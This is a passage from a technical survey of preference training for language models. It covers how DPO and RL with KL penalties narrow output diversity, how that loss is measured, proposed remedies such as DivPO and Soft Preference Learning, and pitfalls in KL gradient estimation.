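| Chosen stays flat under a likelihood term while other responses fall | The term is holding up the one curve that would have given a warning | Judge the run by the other curves |

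It is best to act early when chosen responses start losing probability. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, a variant that strengthens the pull towards the reference model for any chosen response whose probability falls, the figure was 4.21%.

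## Measuring lost diversity and restoring it

Log-probabilities show that a policy has concentrated, but not whether its answers have become more alike. Measuring that requires sampling many answers to the same prompt from the trained policy and from each model it came from, then comparing the answers within each model.

### Comparing many answers to one prompt

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, draw 16 answers per prompt and score each set in four ways:

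- Embedding distance measures meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the average cosine distance over all pairs of vectors. It is 0 when the answers all mean the same.
- The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers.
- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measure wording. The score is the number of unique phrases of one to five tokens, divided by the number that random draws would produce.
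- An entailment classifier measures logical disagreement. A score above 1 means that contradictions between answers outweigh agreements.

The Vendi score needs a little algebra. Put the pairwise similarities of N answers in an N × N matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and divide the matrix by N. Its eigenvalues λ then add up to one, and the score is

exp( −Σ λ log λ )

Sixteen identical answers score 1, two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2, and sixteen unrelated answers score 16. Scores between these are harder to interpret. For example, if every pair among 16 answers has a cosine distance of 0.12, the score is 1.9, even though the answers don't fall into two groups.

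Measures of wording can show rising diversity even as stories become more alike. In stories written by Olmo 3, an open model family, the EAD score, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a trained version, while embedding distance, which measures variety in content, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in EAD probably reflects repetition in the base model's stories. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Gap* that base models asked for stories often produce repetitive text, which lowers any count of unique phrases.

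Length also distorts these counts. Peeperkorn and colleagues warn that phrase counts can overstate the diversity of long texts, while *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Deshpande and colleagues in which common metrics scored short texts as more diverse. The direction of the bias presumably depends on how a metric adjusts for length. Since DPO often lengthens responses, a fair comparison needs answers of similar length, as well as the same prompts and temperature for every model.

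### Lost errors and lost answers

A drop in diversity can be desirable if it comes from removing bad answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two independent samples match. The inverse of that chance is the effective number of answers. In the three-response example, the reference (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has 2.2 effective answers and the optimum at β = 0.1 has 1.6. The whole drop comes from removing A, the bad answer. The effective number of good answers, counting only B and C, is 1.6 both before and after.

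Karouzos and colleagues make this separation on six tasks with checkable answers by computing embedding distance first over all 16 samples, then over only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was still missing when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics. In programming, it was 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, so most of the diversity lost on those two benchmarks was among incorrect answers.

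The comparison probably understates the narrowing in grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, and the trained models' had scores of 1.3 to 1.6. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of answers, and the base model got only about 8.5 of 16 samples right, while the trained models got about 15. For example, if every pair of answers is 0.12 apart, eight answers score 1.7 and sixteen score 1.9.

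When answers can be checked, pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, shows whether variety is useful. On a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every problem. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at 16 samples the first is still at 50% and the second is above 99.99%. Slocum and colleagues make the general point that the formula is concave in p, so with many samples, a small gain on hard problems outweighs an equal loss on easy ones. On HumanEval, Olmo 3's Think model beats its Instruct model on the first attempt, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but after 16 attempts Instruct leads by 98.2% to 95.7%.

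Majority voting, which takes the most frequent of 16 answers, is a less direct test. It raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, but Think started at 93% and had little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues also compare two models that both score about 49% on algebra problems. The one with twice the diversity among correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. They attribute the difference to the diversity of the correct answers, but a vote counts only final answers, so it benefits from disagreement among the wrong answers instead.

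### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that range from summaries and code to stories and contested moral questions. The checkpoints come from three lines of training:

- Think learns to reason step by step. Its SFT data are 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, and then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.
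- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data come from more sources, including several GPT models, and it uses about 260,000 DPO pairs before the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks. For Think, the researchers removed the reasoning and scored only the final answers.

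| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, DPO removed very little diversity, because SFT had already removed most of it. In the Instruct line, DPO removed a substantial amount, though still less than SFT did.

But the −38 in the Instruct row doesn't show what Instruct's SFT data would do to a base model, because Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model. That model had already collapsed to 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT raised diversity by 24 points to 62%, DPO then cut it by 23 points to 39%, and it ended at 34%. These checkpoints also don't show whether DPO would have removed as much diversity from an SFT model that had never collapsed.

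Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO hurt Think less because Think had less diversity left to lose. This can't be the full explanation, because DPO removed 37% of the diversity that Instruct still had and only 11% of Think's. The preference data also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues also argue that a collapsed model has small gaps in implicit reward and therefore small DPO gradients, but DPO weights a pair most heavily when its gap is small. A better argument for small gradients is that near-identical responses have near-identical gradients, which cancel.

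Results on individual tasks differed widely from the averages. The Think line lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of questions about values, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both lines, while judges preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks in the Think line, and on GSM8K in the Instruct line. Reinforcement learning then cut diversity on GSM8K in the Instruct line by 37% of the base model's level, one of the largest single losses in the study.

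Making the Think models answer without reasoning lowered their accuracy by 8 to 32 points on checkable tasks but didn't restore the diversity of their answers. The narrowness therefore comes from the weights, not the reasoning format.

RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive given how little training changed these models' stories. The models kept almost all of the base model's diversity there, but judges preferred their stories to the base model's only half the time. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

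### How much to blame DPO

DPO looks worse in earlier models of the same family. Peeperkorn and colleagues generated 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts and found that DPO reduced diversity more than any other training stage in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and OLMo 2 models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) sampled ten answers per prompt from OLMo 2 7B and found that diversity fell significantly at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. Its metric measures how predictable each answer becomes when a model is given the others as context, so the result doesn't depend on a particular embedding model.

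These findings are compatible with the Olmo 3 study if DPO narrows whatever variety SFT leaves. None of the studies isolates the cause, because none applies the same DPO data to both a broad and a narrow SFT model. Karouzos and colleagues recommend SFT data from many teachers. This is sensible but untested, because Think and Instruct differ in much more than the number of teachers.

If SFT has already made one kind of answer dominant in the reference model, a larger β in DPO preserves that dominance. A team should therefore measure the SFT model's diversity before attributing the loss to DPO, and repair the SFT data if the loss is already present.

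More SFT data can restore lost diversity, and it can also reveal that a model is too diverse. Skobelev and colleagues divide the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two human answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model gives half as many effective answers as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on answers to social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all came close to 1 with enough data. For human solutions to programming tasks, they measured average similarity instead of exact matches. Those ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

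They also prove that the gap between the model's and the humans' matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. The gap must therefore shrink to zero as the divergence does, but the bound is weak at larger divergences. It guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the divergence is at most 0.01 nats, and at 1 nat or more it is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The experiments are better evidence, but they involve SFT, not DPO. They show how to build a reference model with a realistic spread of outputs, which DPO can still narrow afterwards.

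### Try sampling differently first

Raising the sampling temperature requires no further training. It flattens the distribution over each next token, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often, and the resulting errors accumulate over a long answer. In Slocum and colleagues' examples, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 wrote more varied stories but began to produce strings that were not words. Sampling rules such as min-p, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, limit these errors.

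Other methods also leave the model's weights unchanged. Peeperkorn and colleagues use the more diverse base model to steer the trained model's token probabilities, and report that this typically increases diversity with no loss of quality. Another method is to prompt the model to write several responses and give a probability for each, which *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists as effective. Any remedy that requires training should beat these methods on the same quality measure.

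### Choosing rare winners and common losers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) leaves the DPO loss alone and changes the pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build each pair as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses from the model and score them with a reward model.
2. Keep the responses whose reward is within ρ percent of the top of the range as candidates for the chosen response, and those within ρ percent of the bottom as candidates for the rejected one.
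3. Take the rarest of the good candidates as chosen and the most common of the poor ones as rejected.

Rarity can be measured by probability under the model, word frequency, or another language model's rating. At ρ = 0 the method reduces to the usual pairing of best against worst. A larger ρ selects rarer winners with somewhat lower reward.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job, in a fixed format. Before DivPO training, the model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. All valid answers had the same reward, so DivPO mostly paired rare valid answers against common ones. In the online runs, the model generated new pairs as it trained. The figures are averages over the three attributes, and the last column is the product of the first two, which gives the approximate number of different values in 10,000 attempts.

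| Model | Unique values per valid answer | Valid answers | Unique values in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,030 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,440 |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 99.99% | 850 |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,400 |

Lanchantin and colleagues conclude from the first column that DPO reduces diversity in both settings, but the last column shows no reduction with fixed pairs. The untrained model failed the format more than half the time, and a smaller set of valid answers contains fewer repeats. Online DPO collapsed on both measures. DivPO's advantage is large in both columns, and its average reward was within 0.003 of DPO's in both settings. DivPO probably does best online because a name that becomes too common starts to appear as the rejected response.

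The loss of diversity is visible in longer text. In another test, each model generated five keywords for each story title, and the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from those keywords.

| Source of keywords | Unique words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10 | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30 | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50 | 921 | 0.1528 |

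At ρ = 10, DivPO recovers half of the diversity that DPO lost but loses nearly half of the reward that DPO gained, which is about what a mixture of DPO and the untrained model would achieve. At ρ = 30, it is more varied than the untrained model but keeps none of the gain in reward. On the keywords alone, the same setting was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, with 6.4% less reward, so the benefit is much smaller once a model turns the keywords into stories. These measures count words, and the Olmo 3 results are a reason to check embedding distance as well.

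### Separating entropy from the pull to the reference

A reverse KL penalty does two jobs. Written out, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's samples, and it penalises responses that the reference finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y), and it rewards variety. RLHF and DPO give both the coefficient β. Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues' method, gives entropy its own coefficient, α, and maximises

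average of r(y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

All three terms are averages over the policy's samples, so they combine into the average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − α log π(y). The steps of the DPO derivation, with α as the divisor in place of β, then give the optimum

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

This is the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/α. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

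−log σ( α · policy margin − β · reference margin )

which is DPO when α = β.

For the three responses, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.63, C 0.36 and A 0.006. Under ordinary DPO, B stays three times as likely as C at any β. Adjusting α can therefore even out the probabilities of equally good responses, which adjusting β in ordinary DPO can't do.

It also raises the probability of every other rare output. Suppose a hundred million nonsense strings, each as bad as A, together have 1% of the probability under the reference model. The DPO optimum at β = 0.1 gives them a combined probability of about one in a million. With α = 0.2 that rises to 89%, because taking the square root of a tiny probability makes it much larger, and there are so many strings. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and Slocum and colleagues report that their models never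 produced mostly nonsense, though quality fell as α rose.

They trained a Mistral-7B chat model on HH-RLHF and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO with a raised temperature in all nine plots, and beat min-p and two similar sampling rules in six. In a second experiment, they trained a Mistral SFT model on UltraFeedback and tested it on 200 problems each from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

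| Model | GSM8K easy, 1 sample | GSM8K hard, 128 samples | MATH easy, 1 sample | MATH hard, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.2 | 48.8 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| DPO at temperature 1.1 | 26.4 | 54.1 | 17.0 | 30.6 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 24.3 | 58.3 | 18.0 | 29.2 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 | 21.9 | 43.1 | 15.1 | 31.9 |

Soft Preference Learning scores 4 to 12 points lower than DPO on easy problems when only one sample is drawn. It can beat DPO on hard problems with 128 samples, but neither setting of α beats simply sampling at a temperature of 1.1 on both datasets. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems. The method is more useful when a checker can pick the best of many attempts than when users see only one answer.

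### Replacing the reverse KL

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, keep one coefficient but change the divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference's samples, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the derivative f′ is invertible and undefined at u = 0, the implicit reward is β f′(u) plus a constant that cancels within each pair. The loss becomes

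−log σ( β f′(u_c) − β f′(u_r) )

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, which gives DPO. For forward KL, it is −1/u. With β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability unchanged, creating a reward gap of 3 requires cutting the rejected response to 10⁻¹³ of its reference probability under reverse KL, but only to 3% under forward KL.

Forward KL therefore keeps more of the reference model's responses, including bad ones. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the forward-KL optimum as β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, this gives probabilities of 0.06 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.24 for C. A is far more likely than under reverse KL, while the ratio of B to C is still 3 to 1, so all of the added diversity consists of errors.

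Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and sampled 25 responses per test prompt. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording between responses, so a lower score means more diverse responses. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a compromise between the forward and reverse KL divergences.

| Divergence | Accuracy on preferences | Self-BLEU | Distinct two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 0.880 | 0.151 |
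| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL lowers accuracy by 13 points, to near the 50% expected from random guessing. Jensen-Shannon lowers accuracy very little but also adds very little diversity. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 test pairs and a standard error of about 3 points, so the ranking of the middle rows is uncertain.

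### Spreading probability over known successes

It is safer to flatten the distribution only among responses that have proved good. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents, which are models that act in several steps, such as searching a shop and then buying an item. Training an agent with DPO on successful and failed runs can leave it with only one route to its goal.

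Direct Diversity Optimization first collects alternatives. It takes a successful run, restores the environment to a point in the middle, and asks a larger expert model for different actions. The expert plays each one out, and the environment reports success or failure. Training then compares branches from the same point. For a success against a failure, the loss is DPO's. For two successes, it aims at the ratio

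(reference probability of the first / reference probability of the second)^α

At the usual α = 0.5, a reference ratio of 9 to 1 becomes a target of 3 to 1. This flattening applies only to branches that succeeded, so it does not make nonsense more likely. Because the target is finite, the loss for two successful branches stops changing the policy once the policy reaches that ratio.

The trained agent was Qwen3-1.7B, and the tests were two grid games and a simulated web shop. The table gives averages over the three tests. Diversity is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts, so a higher success rate raises it. The last column divides diversity by the success rate, which only roughly removes that effect.

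| Model | Success | Diversity | Diversity / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT reference | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DPO at temperature 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Two versions of DivPO, adapted to the same branches, did about as well as DPO. In the table, a higher temperature lowers success by only one point, although Ko and colleagues write that it increases diversity at the expense of success. Their method's main advantage is that its success rate is 8 points higher than DPO's, with no loss of variety per success. It also helped the agent recover after the researchers replaced one action in a successful run of one grid game. The agent trained with their method still reached the goal 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO.

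The method makes data collection more demanding but does not reduce quality. The expert had 122 billion parameters, and replacing it with a 35-billion-parameter expert lowered success in that game from 0.92 to 0.87. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out most actions with lasting effects in the real world.

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation brings a similar idea to reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold τ for a good response. In each batch, the good response with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every other good response y gets a new reward:

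r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Rewards below τ stay the same. At the optimum, the bonus cancels the differences in reference probability, so all good responses become equally likely. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.11. B and C then each get half the probability, while A stays near zero.

In a toy task, the method works as the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Under ordinary KL-regularised training, the model ended up printing only one of the numbers in all but one run. With the new reward, the model printed both about equally often in many runs and still learned the format.

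Creative questions were harder. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. RLOO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that the method modifies, and the reward comes from a model that was not used in training.

| Training | Reward | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| With anchoring, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
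| With anchoring, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Anchoring lowered the training reward by at most 0.23 points, out of 15.56, and raised the separate reward. It increased variety in wording and probably the number of distinct answers, but embedding diversity stayed below the untrained model's. One likely reason is that the target gives equal probability to each string rather than each idea, so an idea that the model can phrase in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of an idea it can phrase in only one. With long text, the bonus for unlikely responses can also be much larger than any difference in quality above the threshold. At β = 0.1, a good response that is 100 nats less likely than the anchor receives a bonus of 10. A strict τ and a small β limit this problem.

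## When to use reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty

DPO scores only the responses in its dataset, so it never measures how far the policy's own outputs have moved from the reference model. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty measures this distance throughout training, using fresh samples from the policy at every update. This gives better control over the distance, but it takes more computation and needs a reward model or checker to score the samples. The control is still limited, and much of the advantage over DPO seems to come from the fresh samples rather than the penalty.

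### How the control works

PPO and similar algorithms estimate the KL from the answers that the policy writes during training. Writing u for π(y)/π_ref(y), Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three common estimates of the reverse KL:

- k1 = log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = log u + 1/u − 1

At the optimum for β = 0.5 in the three-response example, k1 is −1.27 for A and 0.73 for B and C, while k3 is 1.29 for A and 0.21 for B and C. Both average to the true KL of 0.39 over the policy's samples, but k3 varies less and is never negative. The average of k2 is 0.36, so k2 is slightly biased.

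PPO's usual penalty, described earlier, subtracts β · k1 from each answer's reward. Even with this penalty, β doesn't fully determine where a run ends. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that GPT-2 runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hold the KL near a target:

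error = (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the value used for a 124-million-parameter model, and β is 0.1. If the measured KL is 10, the error is 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the measured KL is 7, the error is −0.125 and β falls to 0.0988. No step changes β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 steps.

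Such a controller can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with adaptive control that started at β = 0.05. The policy moved so far from its starting point that the penalty dominated the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. A larger initial β should make this less likely. Standardising the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues did, also helps because β then has a similar meaning under different reward models.

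### What a bounded KL guarantees

*The Importance of Online Data* gives a limit on how far RLHF can move the policy. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

This is the limit from the section on β, with 2R′ as the largest possible gain in reward. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats.

A KL limit of 40 nats is very loose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL of only about 10 nats.

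The same bound leads to a performance guarantee. As with DPO, the policy falls short of the best attainable objective by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is now the reward model's mean squared error. DPO's coverage constant has to hold for every policy, but here C has to hold only for policies within 2R′/β of the reference, so it is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

In practice, a policy with a bounded KL can still make a response far more likely than it was under the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* points out that a policy at a KL of K can raise the probability of a response by a factor of about exp(K/π(y)), where π(y) is the response's probability under the policy. If the policy writes a response a tenth of the time, a KL of 40 nats would allow a factor of e^400. With these rewards, the exact RLHF optimum never raises a probability by a factor of more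 than e^40, but that is still about 10^17. The theorem shows why RLHF is less exposed to gaps in the data than DPO, but it doesn't guarantee good results at realistic settings.

### Adding a measured penalty to DPO

Hybrid Preference Optimization, also from *The Importance of Online Data*, adds the missing KL term to DPO. Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs, then samples answers from the current policy and adds a reverse KL penalty on those answers, weighted by λ. The sampled answers need no labels, so the method needs no reward model or critic.

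The table shows results for Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three seeds per row.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.50% | 48.98 |

The hybrid method stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and had a higher win rate at both model sizes. The gain in win rate at 2.8 billion parameters is well outside the variation between seeds. The gain at 1.4 billion is less certain, because each method's win rate had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The table has only one DPO setting per size, so a larger β or an earlier checkpoint might have done as well. The hybrid method's win rates were still below those reported for PPO in earlier work with a similar set-up.

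On general chat, the method mainly prevented a drop in quality. Training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75. With the KL term, the score was 8.09. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with the hybrid method.

In the three-response example, an unlabelled penalty favours the mostly-B policy over the mostly-C one, although both have the same DPO loss. Among all policies that make B 900 times as likely as A, the closest to the reference gives B a probability of 0.75 and C 0.25. This is the right result if C is as good as B. But if C is gibberish, the policy now writes it two and a half times as often as the reference did, and the penalty can't correct this because it measures only distance from the reference, not quality.

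### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a KL penalty leads to better outputs at a given distance from the starting policy. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and ran PPO against those. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the curve from this experiment to DPO.

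In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the large reward model's score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, whatever the KL coefficient. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping it sooner would. At a given KL, the penalty did raise the small reward model's score, but that is the score a policy learns to exploit. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to PPO's settings. If it holds generally, the penalty is useful mainly because it makes the stopping point easier to control.

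### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Many training libraries don't apply the penalty they appear to apply. The reverse KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so a change in the policy alters both the log-ratio of each answer and how often that answer occurs. When the KL estimate is part of the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the log-ratio. Tang and Munos work out the consequences for each estimate:

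- The gradient of k1 averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one. The penalty adds noise and has no other effect.
- The gradient of k3 is that of the forward KL.
- The gradient of k2 is correct, even though k2 itself is a biased estimate.

GRPO, which compares a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average, usually puts k3 in the loss. As shown earlier, a forward-KL penalty leaves bad responses more likely than a reverse-KL penalty does. The mismatch is more complicated for answers of many tokens, because the code usually adds up the penalty token by token and ignores how the choice of one token affects the divergence at later ones.

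Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Placement | Gradient of the reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

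Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Scores also rose as β fell, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the policy more at the same β. Using k1 in the reward is still a good choice because it is simple, stable and the only one of the four combinations with the correct gradient.

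### Staying close without a penalty

Some recent recipes, such as Olmo 3's, leave out the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is reliable, which matters less when a program can check each answer. In Shah and colleagues' synchronous runs, the smallest non-zero KL coefficient (β) did best.

Two features of on-policy training slow the policy's drift from the reference even without a penalty. First, PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes from one version to the next, and Gao and colleagues note that this also makes its distance from the original policy grow much more slowly. Second, the policy learns only from answers it already produces. If a checker marks answers right or wrong, the always-correct policy closest to the reference is the reference restricted to its correct answers. Its reverse KL is log(1/p),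 where p is the share of the reference's answers that are correct. This is 0.69 nats for a prompt the reference gets right half the time and 4.6 nats for one it gets right 1% of the time, so the policy can learn a task without moving far from the reference.

But the reward alone doesn't lead to that closest policy. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy with one free parameter per outcome. For two outcomes i and j, log(p_i/p_j) changes at the rate

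p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Under the reference in the three-response example, the average reward is 0.4, so B and C both have an advantage of 0.6. B's term is 0.18 and C's is 0.06, which means that B pulls ahead although the two are equally good. By the time A has fallen to 1%, B is more than 20 times as likely as C, up from 3 times.

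That policy is only about 1.02 nats from the reference, and the policy that keeps the ratio at 3 is 0.92 nats away. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference in KL and still almost lose a good answer. When all outcomes have equal rewards, every advantage is zero, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that the loss happens even then. They are right that a KL penalty opposes the narrowing but does not prevent it. When rewards differ slightly, the KL-regularised optimum can itself be narrow, as the section on β explains.

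In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found losses with and without a reverse-KL penalty when they trained real models on mathematics and database queries. Given many attempts per problem, both kinds of trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. They could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The penalty made results on unfamiliar tasks even worse. Li and colleagues blame the reverse KL, but the runs without it declined too, so the reward objective must be responsible for much of the loss.

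One method sorts the prompts before training. On prompts that the starting model nearly always solves, it drops the reward and applies a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty to answers sampled in advance. On harder prompts, it uses the reward without a penalty. With forward KL, this amounts to SFT on the model's own answers to problems it has mastered, mixed with reinforcement learning on the rest. The method beat GRPO both with one attempt per problem and with many. The improvement may come from continuing to train on the model's own answers as much as from the direction of the KL.

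A penalty is more useful when the samples are out of date. Large training runs often generate answers with an older copy of the policy to keep hardware from sitting idle. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on answers from copies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable with no penalty and stable at β = 0.005, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They add that regularly resetting the reference can close the remaining performance gap.

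### PPO against DPO on the same data

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, where PPO's advantage was smaller than the large one in the SafeRLHF results above. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. Against iterative DPO, it preferred PPO's answer in 36% and iterative DPO's in 28%.

PPO did far better on programming problems. The next table gives the percentage of problems that Code Llama 34B solved. For APPS, the model had five attempts. For CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

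| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

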